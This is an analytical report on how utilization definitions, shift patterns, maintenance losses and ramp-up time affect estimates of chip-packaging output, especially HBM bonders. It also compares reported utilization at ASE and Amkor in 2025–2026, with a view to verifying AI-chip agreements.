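# Utilization, shift patterns and ramp-up time in estimates of chip-packaging output

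## What a count of packaging tools leaves out

Packaging is the stage of chip manufacturing that turns dies, the finished pieces of silicon, into parts that a customer can mount on a circuit board. A packaging line attaches the dies to a base, connects them electrically, seals them and tests the result. An analyst estimating a line's output usually starts with the number of machines and how many dies each can handle in an hour. Those two numbers give only the most the line could make in an hour. To estimate a year's output, the analyst also needs to know how many hours the machines actually run. Two plants with identical equipment can differ fourfold in output just because one works a single shift and the other never closes. The analyst also needs the share of output that is good and, for a new line, the number of months it takes to reach full volume. All of this is harder to see from outside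 than the number of machines, and getting it wrong can easily distort the estimate more than miscounting the machines would.

### Stacked memory, bonders and CoWoS

AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, depend heavily on packaging. Each combines advanced processor dies with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking DRAM dies on a base die. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC joins them using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring, and mounts the assembly on a substrate. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. On those figures, memory stacking and packaging limited accelerator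 production that year more than the supply of processor dies did.

Stacking HBM calls for a thermocompression bonder, which Patel (2022), in *Advanced Packaging Part 3*, contrasts with the ordinary "flip chip" method. In that method, a tool places many dies and an oven then heats the whole batch until the solder melts. Because the materials in a package expand at different rates, the oven can warp them and leave uneven joints. A thermocompression bonder presses one die at a time into place and heats it from above, so that only the die and its solder get hot. HBM dies need this method because they are so thin, about 30 microns in the twelve-die stack that SK hynix was then preparing. Patel put an advanced bonder at 500 to 1,000 dies an hour and about $1.25 million, against 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour and about $450,000 for a flip-chip placement tool. Those figures date from January 2022 and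 vary widely with the accuracy required, but the difference in speed explains why an HBM maker needs so many bonders.

Bonders are natural to count because they are slow, specialized machines that a factory must buy in quantity, and proposals for international agreements on AI chips give a reason to count them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that inspectors could monitor production because it depends on so few companies: TSMC dominates CoWoS, and only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. They add that tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips would strengthen control over factories as the computing needed for a violation falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods, includes inspections to check that chip plants have the capacity they claim. Counting bonders would be one way to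 check this for packaging.

Some of the data already exist. According to TrendForce (2025), Hanmi Semiconductor was SK hynix's only supplier of HBM bonders until ASMPT joined it in late 2024, and Hanwha Semitech followed in 2025. With so few sellers, sales records could cover most of the machines. Vendors sometimes publish sales figures too. I-Connect007's *ASMPT Wins New Orders for Nineteen Chip-to-Substrate TCB Tools* gives the size of one order and puts ASMPT's installed base above 500 tools.

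Even a perfect count of tools has limits unrelated to running hours. A bonder may be used for something other than HBM. Intel owned nearly 300 bonders in 2022, by Patel's account, and used many on packages that the flip-chip method could have handled. Patel also wrote that TSMC had not followed Intel in using thermocompression for logic chips, so a count on a CoWoS line has to cover whichever placement machines the line uses. Counterpoint Research's *Hybrid Bonding Expands from Logic to Memory* expects HBM makers to adopt hybrid bonding, which does away with solder bumps, on a mass scale around 2029–2030, so the machines to count may change. Bonders also set a line's output only if nothing else on the line is slower. Applied Materials, an equipment maker, reports from capacity studies of medium and large wafer plants that almost any group of tools can become the bottleneck. The calculations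 below assume that the bonders are the bottleneck.

### From machines to good units

The estimate itself is a single multiplication:

*good units a year = tools × rated units per hour × 8,760 × running fraction × yield*

There are 8,760 hours in a year, whether or not the plant is open; this is calendar time. Yield is the share of units that turn out good. The running fraction is the part of calendar time that a tool spends making product, and it has three factors of its own:

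*running fraction = scheduled share × uptime × loading*

The scheduled share is the fraction of calendar time in which the line has staff and is meant to run. Uptime is the fraction of those hours in which the tool is not down for maintenance or breakdowns. Loading is the fraction of uptime that the tool spends processing product.

Ten bonders rated at 750 dies an hour would place 65.7 million dies a year if they never stopped. At a running fraction of 50% they place about 32.9 million, enough for 2.7 million stacks of twelve. The yield has to refer to the same unit as the answer, which is easy to get wrong with stacks. If 98% of placements succeed and one bad die spoils a stack, only 78% of stacks survive (0.98^12), and the line delivers 2.1 million good ones. An analyst who applied the 98% to whole stacks would overestimate output by about a quarter.

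An output estimate multiplies its inputs together, so a given percentage error in any one of them has the same effect on the result. But large errors are more likely in some inputs than in others. An inspector who walks through a plant on a weekday morning is unlikely to miss half the bonders, but could easily miss that the plant has no night shift.

### Six states for every hour

Chip manufacturers already have a common vocabulary for machine hours in the E10 standard, which SEMI, the industry association for chip equipment and materials, first published in 1986 and has revised many times. E10 divides all of a tool's time into six non-overlapping states. The table shows what each state includes, according to FabTime (2009), a company that sells factory-tracking software. It also sorts one week of an imaginary bonder's time into those states. The bonder's plant runs three 8-hour shifts from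 Monday to Friday and closes at the weekend.

| State | What belongs in it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Processing product, including rework | 84 |
| Standby | Able to run but idle, for lack of work or of an operator | 12 |
| Engineering | Experiments and process trials on a working tool | 6 |
| Scheduled downtime | Preventive maintenance, change of consumables, setup | 8 |
| Unscheduled downtime | Repair, waiting for repair, checks afterwards | 10 |
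| Non-scheduled | Unstaffed shifts, factory shutdowns | 48 |
| Total | | 168 |

The hours are illustrative and show how the states nest; measured downtime differs a good deal between machines and products. Subtracting the non-scheduled hours from 168 leaves 120, which E10 calls operations time, for a scheduled share of 71%. Subtracting both kinds of downtime leaves 102 hours, so uptime is 85% of scheduled time. The tool spent 84 of those 102 hours on product, a loading of 82%. Multiplying the three ratios cancels the intermediate totals and leaves 84 hours out of 168, a running fraction of 50%.

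Two classification rules affect the result. Engineering hours count as uptime because the tool works, but they yield nothing for sale, so they lower the loading in this scheme. An hour lost for lack of workers is standby if the shift has staff but nobody is free to run the bonder, and non-scheduled if the whole shift has no staff. Neither kind of hour produces any output, but the two count very differently in the next figure.

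### Utilization and its denominators

"Utilization" often does not mean the running fraction. FabTime defines it as productive time divided by productive plus standby time. By that definition, the imaginary bonder's utilization is 84 out of 96 hours, or 87.5%, although the machine made product for only half the week. Definitions with other denominators give different figures from the same log.

| Productive time (84 hours) divided by | Denominator, hours | Result |
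|---|---|---|
| Productive + standby | 96 | 87.5% |
| Uptime | 102 | 82% |
| Scheduled hours | 120 | 70% |
| All hours | 168 | 50% |

Only the bottom row can be used directly in the output formula. SEMI lists two measures in E10, "operational" and "total" utilization, which correspond to the last two rows.

The gap is widest for a plant that works few hours. Suppose a plant runs one 8-hour shift five days a week, and its bonder is down for 2 of those 40 hours, makes product for 36.1 and sits idle for 1.9. Its utilization by the narrow definition is 95%, because it makes product for 36.1 of the 38 hours it is available, but its running fraction is only 21% of the 168-hour week. An analyst who read the 95% as a share of the calendar would overestimate output more than fourfold, and one who took it to mean the plant was nearly full would miss most of what the machines could produce with more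 staff.

Factory managers use the narrow definition because utilization measured this way determines how long work waits in front of a machine. INFICON's *Improve Fab Cycle Time by Tracking the Right Equipment Reliability Metrics*, from the instrument maker that bought FabTime in 2024, gives a rule for a single tool with fairly irregular arrivals and processing times. The total time a batch takes, divided by the shortest time it could take, equals 1/(1 − utilization). In INFICON's example, a tool is down for 16.8 hours of a 168-hour week and productive for 126. Its utilization is 126/151.2, or 83%, and a batch takes six times the minimum. If the downtime became standby time, utilization would fall to 75% and the multiple to four, with the same output. At 95% utilization, a batch would take twenty times the minimum.

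A commercial plant has a reason to leave some standby time in its schedule, because customers care about delivery dates. An owner who wanted the largest yearly total and could tolerate long queues would have less reason to do so. This is a reason to treat loading as a choice, within limits, and not to apply a commercial plant's figure to every kind of operator.

Plants can also change the denominator without changing anything on the factory floor. Robinson's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* describes plants that put tools into a "soft idle" state when business is slow and record the time as non-scheduled. If the imaginary plant did this with the bonder's 12 standby hours, the bonder would still have made product for 84 hours, but its utilization would rise from 87.5% to 100% by the narrow definition and from 70% to 78% by the one based on scheduled hours.

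"Availability" has the same problem. Robinson finds four versions of it useful, which differ in whether engineering hours count as available and whether the denominator includes non-scheduled hours. Depending on the version, the bonder's availability is 57%, 61%, 80% or 85%. Maintenance teams prefer the versions without non-scheduled time, since they do not decide when a plant closes. Finance departments usually want all the hours included, and an output estimate needs them included too.

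Overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) avoids much of this when a company follows the standard. SEMI defines it in a companion document, E79, under the name overall equipment efficiency. It is the product of three ratios, which FabTime (2011) sets out:

*OEE = availability × performance × quality*

Availability is the share of total time that the tool is able to work. Performance compares what the tool processed during that uptime with what it could have processed at its theoretical speed, so both idle hours and slow running reduce it. Quality is the share of good units, weighted by the time they take to make. Suppose the bonder works at 95% of its rated speed while it is productive and 98% of its units are good. Availability is 102/168, or 61%; performance is 84 × 0.95 / 102, or 78%; and OEE, the product of all three measures, is about 47%. FabTime describes OEE as the percentage of total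 time that the tool would have needed, at full speed, to make only the good units it made.

This makes OEE the most convenient single number for an outside estimate, because tools × rated speed × 8,760 × OEE gives good units. OEE also accounts for slow running, which the output formula handles only if the rated speed is realistic for the product. The estimate works only if OEE was calculated over total time. E79 counts non-scheduled hours as a loss of availability, but a plant that calculated OEE over its 120 scheduled hours would report 65% instead of 47%.

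A low OEE is also weak evidence of poor machines, because OEE falls when soft demand leaves machines idle. In INFICON's *FabTime Newsletter* (2024), CC Lam of the chipmaker onsemi, who had moved from a wafer plant to assembly and test, observed that managers there watched OEE closely even when demand was soft. A packaging plant with a low OEE may have spare capacity, which a capacity estimate has to find.

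### Shifts and crews

Of the factors in the running fraction, the scheduled share has the widest plausible range, and the easiest arithmetic.

| Pattern | Hours a week | Scheduled share | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-hour shift, five days | 40 | 24% | 2,086 |
| Two 8-hour shifts, five days | 80 | 48% | 4,171 |
| Three 8-hour shifts, five days | 120 | 71% | 6,257 |
| Continuous operation | 168 | 100% | 8,760 |

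Public holidays and annual shutdowns would slightly lower the figures in the first three rows. People who say "running day and night" may mean either of the last two patterns, but the one that includes weekends has 40% more scheduled hours.

A plant that never closes runs 168 hours a week, so it needs several crews in rotation. Four is the usual minimum, which gives each crew an average of 42 hours a week. With 12-hour shifts, two crews share the days and two share the nights. One crew of each pair works two days, rests two, works three, rests two, works two and rests three, while the other works on the days the first rests. Each crew works seven shifts every fourteen days, and the bonders always have operators. Covering holidays, illness and training requires some overtime or a relief crew.

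Moving from one shift to continuous operation requires no new bonders, but it requires at least four times as many operators, as well as technicians who can repair machines overnight. If a plant's owner has something to hide, staffing may limit output more than the machines do. The extra workers may also be easier for an inspector to notice than the machines, through payrolls, canteens or a full car park at night.

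A plant that operates around the clock can still lose production time to maintenance. A reader told the FabTime newsletter about a wafer plant in the late 1980s that stopped entirely for one 8-hour shift every Wednesday, just under 5% of the week, to do all its maintenance at once. Under E10 this is scheduled downtime, so the plant's scheduled share stays at 100% and its uptime falls. In the same newsletter, V. A. Ames of the industry research group ISMI advised plants to keep every maintenance job under eight hours, because much time can be wasted when one technician hands unfinished work to another at a shift change.

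### The first year of a new line

The figures so far describe a line that is already running steadily. A new bonder produces nothing on the day it arrives, because engineers first have to install and tune it, and the line has to pass qualification, the tests that a customer requires before accepting its output. Volume then rises as operators gain experience and yield improves. This whole period is the ramp-up, and utilization figures can omit it. Robinson notes that tools under installation are among the main cases of non-scheduled time for individual machines, so most of the ratios above exclude them, whereas a bonder count already includes them.

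A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Let a line make nothing for *T* months while engineers install and qualify it, and let its output then rise in a straight line to the full rate over *R* months. During the rise it averages half the full rate, so it loses *R*/2 months' worth of output on top of the *T* months of nothing:

*first-year output ÷ full-year output = (12 − T − R/2) / 12*

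With three months of installation and a six-month ramp, first-year output is (12 − 3 − 3)/12, or 50%, of a full year's output. The ten bonders that could deliver 2.1 million good stacks a year would deliver about 1.1 million in their first year. Each extra month of installation lowers that share by 8 percentage points, and each extra month of ramp lowers it by 4.

The formula holds only when *T* + *R* is 12 or less. Above 12, the line does not reach its full rate by the end of the year, and the share becomes (12 − *T*)²/(24*R*). Equipment often arrives in batches, which lowers output further for the later arrivals. If half of a line's bonders arrive in January and half in July, each with the same three-month installation and six-month rise, the January half produces 50% of a full year's output. The July half starts producing only in October and reaches 6%. Together they produce 28% of the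 output estimated from a year-end count of machines.

The straight-line ramp is a simplification. A packaging line loses more than *R*/2 if its yield stays low for months and then improves quickly, and less if it reaches most of its full output early. An analyst who takes a low yield or a low running fraction from a line's first months has already included part of the ramp, and so risks counting the same loss twice. The effect of a slow start shrinks over longer periods. The line with *T* = 3 and *R* = 6 makes 50% of full output in its first year, 75% over its first two years and 90% over five, whereas a missing night shift reduces output by the same share every year.

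## How bonders and other assembly tools spend their hours

The hypothetical bonder in the previous section was able to work for 85% of its scheduled hours and spent 82% of that time on product. Two factory studies show how real machines compare, although both cover ordinary die bonders, which are simpler than the thermocompression bonders that stack HBM. An ordinary die bonder picks dies off a sawn wafer and glues them with epoxy to a lead frame, the metal strip that carries a simple package's contacts. It doesn't heat each die to melt solder, but it also picks, aligns and places dies, and it stops for many of the same reasons as a thermocompression bonder.

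### A plant with many products

Suraphan (2022), in *Availability Improvement of Die Attach Machines*, studied a Thai contract packager between January and October 2022. The plant had 185 die bonders of ten models. She focused on the 16 ESEC 2100XPs because that model had the lowest utilization. Their overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) averaged 78.2%, the product of 81.9% availability, 95.7% performance and 99.8% quality. Most of the loss came from hours when a bonder could not work.

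Changing from one product to another accounted for 47% of the lost time. Suraphan timed technicians through the 38 steps of a changeover, which lasted 111 minutes on average.

| Part of the changeover | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Clearing the previous lot | 0.9 |
| Fetching and checking parts and materials | 15.3 |
| Swapping the fitted parts | 7.6 |
| Setting up wafer handling | 30.0 |
| Setting up die pick-up | 24.4 |
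| Setting up lead-frame handling | 17.5 |
| Setting up epoxy dispensing and die position | 11.2 |
| Checking the epoxy | 4.5 |

Swapping the parts took less than eight minutes. The technician spent three-quarters of the changeover time adjusting the machine for a new wafer, die, frame and glue pattern. If the lost time in Suraphan's breakdown is the same as the shortfall in availability, changeovers took about 8.5% of the bonders' hours, or roughly one changeover for every 24 hours that the plant wanted a machine to run.

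Some of this was avoidable. Technicians started preparing only after the bonder had stopped, although they could have done eight of the 38 steps while it finished the previous lot. A technician who discovered an expired tube of epoxy during a changeover had to skip the lot or wait 8 to 24 hours for a new tube to thaw. Some technicians sent wafers back to the store because the number on the wafer did not match the one in the computer system. New technicians waited for experienced colleagues to solve problems.

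Preparing more in advance shortened changeovers by 18%, and availability rose to 84.57% and OEE to 81.28%. It's hard to say how much of that gain will last. Monthly availability had already ranged from 79.6% to 84.4% before the changes, and the shorter changeovers account for only about 1.5 of the 2.7 points gained.

Suraphan's utilization and OEE figures must have different denominators. Utilization rose from 58.61% to 62.35% but was well below OEE in both periods, and OEE cannot exceed the share of time spent on product. She excludes planned stops, such as maintenance, from the hours on which she bases availability, so her 82% is probably somewhat higher than uptime measured over all scheduled hours. The denominator in her utilization formula is unclear.

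### Twenty identical bonders

In *Efficiency Analysis of Die Attach Machines Using Overall Equipment Effectiveness Metrics*, Guste, Mariñas and Ong (2024) followed 20 ASM8312 die bonders at a Philippine contract packager from August to December 2022. The plant ran three 8-hour shifts a day, seven days a week. It had bought all 20 machines in April 2017 and used them for the same type of product.

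The malfunction log is the most useful part of this study because it covers every machine. Guste and colleagues report that each bonder lost between 8,548 and 11,356 minutes to malfunctions over the five months, and 18 of the 20 lost less than 9,400. The average loss was about 4% of calendar time, which is modest for a simple bonder in its sixth year of service on a line that never closes.

The paper then calculated OEE only for the worst machine, number 10, and got 43.57%. It recommended extra checks but did not report a result after any improvement.

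| | Suraphan | Guste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bonders behind the OEE figure | 16 of one model | The worst of 20 |
| Availability | 81.9%, later 84.6% | 79.4% |
| Performance | 95.7% | 64.6% |
| Quality | 99.8% | 84.9% |
| OEE | 78.2%, later 81.3% | 43.6% |
| Largest loss | Product changes | Idling and short stops |

The two availability figures are close but have different causes. On machine 10, breakdowns took 16.55% of the time and set-up only 4.02%, which together account for the whole shortfall in availability. Idling and short stops took another 21.92%, and slow running took 13.47%.

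Several of the figures for machine 10 are inconsistent. Its logged malfunctions come to about 5% of calendar time, a third of the reported breakdown loss. The repair times listed for its five main faults total 118,900 minutes, more than half of the five months, which is impossible for a machine that was available 79% of the time. The quality rate stayed between 84.86% and 84.90% every month, which is oddly steady for a figure based on measured rejects. The 44% OEE is therefore weak evidence about die bonders in general.

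This result may not be an outlier, though. From August to November, machine 10 had no more malfunctions than some of its neighbours, but its OEE was only 43% to 46%. If those figures are right, the plant's other bonders may have been nearly as unproductive, for reasons that a breakdown log does not record.

Short stops are a likely source of lost time, and plants often record them badly. *Improving OEE data quality by automated data collection through identifying productivity potentials*, which describes a project on wire bonders (the machines that connect a die to its package with fine wire), notes that losses written down by hand differ from losses as SEMI defines them, and that catching every stoppage as it happens is difficult. If a plant misses some stops and calculates performance from the ones it recorded, it will report too high a figure. Dividing the units produced by the units the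 machine should have produced avoids this problem.

### What stops a thermocompression bonder

A thermocompression bonder has all of these losses, plus others caused by heat. The bond head, which holds the die, must be cool enough to pick it up, hot enough to melt the solder and cool again for the next die. *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), a presentation by the bonder maker Kulicke & Soffa, describes one process in which heating takes 40% of the cycle, cooling 31%, and movement and alignment the remaining 29%. At 1,000 dies an hour shared between two heads, each head heats and cools about 12,000 times a day. Heaters and nozzles on an epoxy die bonder don't face this wear, so the two factory studies may understate maintenance on an HBM line.

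Underfill, the material that fills the gaps between stacked dies and supports the solder joints, also affects how often a bonder needs cleaning. In Kulicke & Soffa's comparison, underfill applied as a paste before bonding can contaminate the tool, a film is less likely to, and dipping the die in flux and adding the underfill after bonding avoids the problem. Two HBM makers with the same bonders could therefore have different cleaning schedules.

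The table below lists the main losses. The last column is a judgement based on how each fault develops; neither factory study tested how long a plant can put off the work.

| Loss | What it involves | Whether it can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Changing product | Fitting new parts, then realigning the machine | Yes, if the plant runs longer batches |
| Replacing nozzles and bond heads | Removing worn parts, levelling and testing new ones | Days to weeks, with a rising risk of cracked or tilted dies |
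| Cleaning | Removing residue from the surfaces that touch the die | Hours |
| Calibration | Checking cameras, force and temperature against a reference | Days to weeks, until the error exceeds the tolerance |
| Short stops | Clearing a jam or a die that the nozzle failed to lift | No |
| Breakdowns | Finding the fault, repairing it and checking the first units | No |
| Waiting | Standing ready without dies, materials or an operator | Not maintenance; more stock and staff reduce it |

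Short stops are easy to count twice. The OEE scheme counts them as lost performance, not lost availability. An analyst who uses the formula from the previous section has to deduct them from either the rated speed or the uptime, but not both.

The rated speed needs checking too. Kulicke & Soffa lists a "sprint" speed of 3,000 dies an hour for its 2015 machine, but only about 900 to 1,100 for the processes then in production. The company also claims that handing film-coated dies to the bond head at 150°C instead of 80°C raised a two-headed machine's output from 1,236 to 1,726 dies an hour. That is a 40% gain in the same running hours, more than better maintenance could add to a bonder with 85% uptime.

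These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the presentation gives no figures for uptime or mean time between failures. Packaging cost models may not include an uptime figure either. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025) calculates assembly cost by multiplying the time dies spend on each placement or bonding machine by that machine's cost per second. Its assembly equations have no term for uptime, so a user can allow for downtime only by raising the cost per second. For example, a $1.25 million bonder written off over five years costs about 0.8 cents a second if it never stops and 1.6 cents if it runs 50% of the time. Such a model can therefore give a sensible cost without containing an uptime figure that could be used to estimate output.

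### Skipped maintenance and spoiled stacks

An operator in a hurry can postpone maintenance, but the gain is limited. If a bonder with 85% uptime loses 5% of its scheduled hours to planned maintenance, about the same share as the wafer plant with the weekly shutdown, skipping all of it would raise output by about 6% until the neglected parts began to fail.

Whether postponing maintenance brings a real gain depends on how the neglected part fails. Guste and colleagues asked operators and engineers to score each fault on machine 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A jammed lead frame scored only 2 for difficulty of detection, because it stops the machine. A contaminated pick-up tool scored 7, and loose screws in the work holder, which keeps the frame flat, scored 8. A bonder with faults like these can keep running but place dies badly. They recommend checking the pick-up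 tool every two hours and, at every wafer change, the needle that pushes dies off the wafer. A plant that follows this advice can put off cleaning for part of a shift at most.

Hidden faults reduce output much more when dies are stacked. Suppose skipping cleaning gives a line 3% more running time but lowers the success rate of each placement from 99.8% to 99%. For a package with one die, output still rises by about 2%. For a stack of twelve, the share of good stacks falls from 97.6% to 88.6%, and output drops by more than 6%. For the twelve-die stack, a fall of a quarter of a percentage point in placement success would be enough to cancel the gain in running time.

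An HBM line therefore has less to gain from deferred maintenance than most packaging lines, and its operator would notice the damage only after testing the stacks. Inspection inside the bonder reveals problems sooner. Kulicke & Soffa's 2015 machine could already detect cracked dies and contamination and measure how accurately it had placed each die. A line with better inspection can safely postpone more maintenance, because it can stop when the measurements worsen rather than on a fixed date.

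### One product or many

Longer batches are a safer way to gain hours. If the Thai plant had never changed products on its ESEC 2100XP bonders, and nothing else had changed, availability would have been about 90% instead of 82%, and output would have been a tenth higher. The Philippine bonders all made the same sort of product, and even the worst machine lost only 4% to set-up. The comparison between the two plants is rough, but it also suggests that fewer product changes save hours.

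Guste and colleagues use a "world-class" benchmark that also sets availability at 90%. Combined with 95% performance and 99% quality, this gives an OEE of 85%, which they describe as a goal that often only large-scale production can reach.

A line that makes one product also avoids other losses. It always uses the same materials, so the next batch of epoxy or film can be ready before anyone asks for it. Its technicians see the same faults repeatedly and learn to fix them. A contract packager has to match each lot to the right wafers, parts and instructions, and the Thai technicians lost time when any of these was missing.

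A contract packager also needs machines for developing new products. In Suraphan's figures, 27 of the plant's 185 die bonders, or 15%, were for introducing new products and the other 158 were for ordinary production. An inspector would count all 185. If the plant moved the 27 to ordinary production, it would have 17% more bonders there without buying any.

HBM lines are closer to the single-product case, since each maker stacks large numbers of nearly identical dies. Makers still have to adjust their lines for a new generation or a taller stack, and engineers need bonder time to prepare. A concealed line that made one type of stack for years could avoid most of these interruptions.

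### Waiting for the slowest step

Even a well-maintained bonder can sit idle if the next step is too slow. Suppose that ten bonders can place 7,500 dies an hour but the next step can take only 6,000. The bonders can work ahead until the storage for unfinished stacks is full, but after that they can run only 80% of the time. To raise output, the plant would have to expand the slower step, because more bonder operators would not help.

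Plants accept idle time on some tools because machines come in whole numbers and differ widely in price. A line that needs 2.2 testers must have three, and each will be busy 73% of the time. Patel points out that the ovens used in ordinary flip-chip assembly are cheap and can handle the output of many placement tools. Running such an oven part-empty makes sense if that keeps the expensive machines busy.

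Uneven flow causes idle time even when every step has the same average speed. When a saw breaks down, the bonders after it run out of dies, and they cannot make up the lost hours later because they cannot run faster than their rated speed. A stock of sawn wafers in front of the bonders protects them from such stoppages but lengthens delivery times.

The Thai plant was struggling to keep up with orders, yet die attach had the lowest utilization of its 11 main steps, at 68%. Among the ten bonder models, utilization ranged from 59% to 80%. Bonders probably sat idle because other steps limited output or because the free machines could not handle the products customers wanted, since the plant as a whole did not lack work. Extra hours on the ESEC 2100XP would have added little to the plant's total output unless they went to a product that was short of machines.

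### Uptime and loading for an estimate

Dividing utilization by availability in Suraphan's figures gives a rough loading of 72% for the ESEC 2100XP. If availability was also about 82% for die attach as a whole and for the busiest model, their loading was 83% and 98%. Her availability figure leaves out planned stops, so the true loading may have been a little higher.

The ranges below apply to scheduled hours, not calendar time.

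| Type of line | Uptime | Loading | Scheduled hours spent on product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract packager with mixed products | 75–85% | 70–85% | 53–72% |
| One product, with bonders as the slowest step | 80–90% | 85–95% | 68–86% |

The uptime range for the mixed line comes from the two factory studies, with the lower end reduced by a few percentage points for planned maintenance, which Suraphan excludes. For the single-product line, the upper end of 90% is Suraphan's availability figure without changeovers, and the lower end of 80% allows for planned maintenance and the extra wear that heating causes. The loading range of 85% to 95% is a judgement that assumes the line's owner has sized the other steps to keep the bonders busy. It excludes bonders set aside for development, which an analyst should first subtract from the count.

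All the uptime and loading values, including those for the single-product line, come from epoxy die bonders in 2022 or from inference. Only the speeds, the heating and cooling times and the contamination risks come from thermocompression bonders of the kind that HBM makers use, and those are one vendor's claims from 2016. Data from a working HBM line's maintenance log could shift the uptime range by several points in either direction. They could not raise the upper limit much, because a bonder that already spends 86% of its scheduled hours on product could add at most 16% to its productive time by running without a pause.

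## ASE and Amkor: reported utilization and new lines, 2025–2026

The uptime and loading ranges in the previous section are based on two factories and a good deal of judgement. Large contract packagers regularly report utilization to investors, so their figures are the obvious source of commercial norms. ASE Technology, a Taiwanese company with about 100,000 employees, also assembles electronic equipment, but the figures below cover only its packaging and testing business. Amkor says it is the largest contract packager headquartered in the United States. Each company reports a single average across many plants and many kinds of machine, which can be badly wrong for any one line.

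### Utilization from the 50s to the 80s

ASE's utilization rose slowly from late 2025 to mid-2026. Kenneth Hsiang, its head of investor relations, put it in the high 70s (percent) for the third quarter of 2025, according to AllMind's *Q3 2025 ASE Technology Holding Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026) gives about 80% for the fourth quarter. Hsiang put utilization at about 80% for the first quarter of 2026, in the call transcribed in MarketBeat's *ASE Technology Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026), and at 80–85% for the second, in StatementDog's *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

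Amkor's utilization started much lower. Its chief executive, Kevin Engel, said in July 2026 that average utilization had risen from the 50s into the 70s, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Amkor Technology Inc Earnings Call* (2026). In the table, LEAP is ASE's abbreviation for "leading-edge advanced packaging", which covers packaging and testing mostly for AI and other computing chips.

| Period | Company | Utilization | State of the lines |
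|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | ASE | High 70s | LEAP and older advanced lines generally full |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | ASE | About 80% | Growth led by LEAP and testing |
| First quarter 2026 | ASE | About 80% | New lines in tuning, older ones merging |
| Second quarter 2026 | ASE | 80–85% | Close to full, apart from lines entering service |
| First half 2026 | Amkor | From the 50s into the 70s | Several technology platforms at full capacity |

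Engel's wording could describe anything from a rise in utilization from 59% to 70%, which would mean 19% more output from the same machines, to a rise from 50% to 79%, which would mean 58% more. Amkor's revenue for the half-year was 26% higher than a year earlier. Engel did not make clear whether he was comparing the same two periods. If he was, an increase from 55% to 70% could account for all of that growth without any new machines.

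Amkor's sales can also change quickly. Amkor (2026) reported sales of $1.90 billion for the second quarter of 2026, up 26% on the year, which implies about $1.5 billion for the second quarter of 2025. In the third quarter of 2025 they were $1.99 billion, nearly a third higher. Three months is too short for new machines to explain much of that increase, although prices and product mix may have contributed. A packager with seasonal customers, such as phone makers, needs enough machines for its busiest months and leaves some idle in the others. Its utilization in a slow quarter is therefore a poor guide to how much it could make.

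Profit margins are a poor substitute for a utilization figure. Amkor (2026) reported that its third-quarter sales were almost the same as a year earlier but its gross margin rose from 14.3% to 18.3%. Sales of advanced products fell by 3% while sales of mainstream products rose by 18%, and Engel mentioned weak demand in communications. Utilization probably fell on some lines and rose on others.

ASE's growth in 2026 depended more on new capacity. Its packaging and testing revenue rose 12% between the first and second quarters, but an increase in utilization from 80% to 85% would add only 6%. The rest must have come from additional machines, higher prices or more expensive products. Tien Wu, ASE's chief operating officer, told investors in July that the company was so short of capacity that it would have to add 12–13% more to grow by 12–13% in the next quarter.

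### How full lines and idle ones average 80%

In April 2026 Hsiang called ASE's 80% utilization figure "slightly misleading". He said the lines had been busier than that, but ASE was installing LEAP capacity that would earn most of its revenue in the fourth quarter, and it was consolidating older lines. Both lowered the average because the machines involved counted as capacity while they produced little or nothing.

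Three imaginary plants, each with 100 identically rated machines, show how much an average of 80% can conceal.

| How the machines run | Average | If orders rise |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 at 80% | 80% | Output can rise by 25% at once |
| 80 full, 20 new ones still in tuning | 80% | No increase now, 25% once the new machines qualify |
| 50 advanced machines full, 50 older ones at 60% | 80% | Output can rise by 25%, but only in older products |

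Of these plants, only the one with all its machines at 80% has spare capacity for a customer who needs advanced packages next month. An analyst who sees only the 80% figure would treat the plants alike.

In the third quarter of 2025, ASE's advanced lines were full but its average utilization was still in the high 70s, so it resembled the plant with half-idle older machines. By the second quarter of 2026, its reported average had hardly changed, although wire bonding and testing were tight too. Hsiang said that capacity was generally very close to full apart from lines being placed into service, so ASE now resembled the plant with 20 new machines.

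If ASE's working lines ran at 95% in the second quarter, an average of 80–85% would mean that about 11–16% of the capacity it counted was in this unproductive state. Raising that capacity to 95% too would increase output by 12–19%. The 95% is an assumption, and an outsider would have to know the real figure to turn a company average into an estimate for a working line.

The average also depends on how ASE weights each kind of line. LEAP brought in 13% of ASE's packaging and testing revenue in 2025, according to StatementDog's *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. If ASE weighted its lines by revenue, a fall in LEAP utilization from 100% to 50% would lower the company average by only 6.5 percentage points. Weighting by number of machines might give the costly LEAP lines even less influence, since a packager owns many wire bonders and testers.

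Utilization also varies by location. StatementDog's *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2025) lists low utilization at ASE's overseas plants among the company's risks. Wu later said that ASE develops automated lines in Taiwan and moves them abroad only once it is satisfied with their efficiency. An inspector who applied the company average in 2025 would probably have overestimated the output of an overseas plant and underestimated that of a busy plant in Taiwan.

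### An unknown denominator

Neither Hsiang nor Engel said what denominator he used for these figures. Hsiang treated 80% as low enough to need explaining, which suggests that ASE was not dividing by every hour of the year. By that measure, 80% would be remarkably high, because the previous section's range for a contract packager with mixed products was 53–72% of scheduled hours only.

ASE therefore probably leaves downtime out of its denominator, or compares its output with a practical maximum that already allows for downtime. The same may be true of Amkor, since Engel described whole technology platforms as operating at full capacity. If so, the reported figure is close to the loading. The table shows this figure multiplied by the 75–85% uptime from the previous section, on the assumption that the plants run around the clock.

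| | Reported utilization | Implied running fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Amkor at its low point | 50–59% | 38–50% |
| Amkor in mid-2026 | 70–79% | 53–67% |
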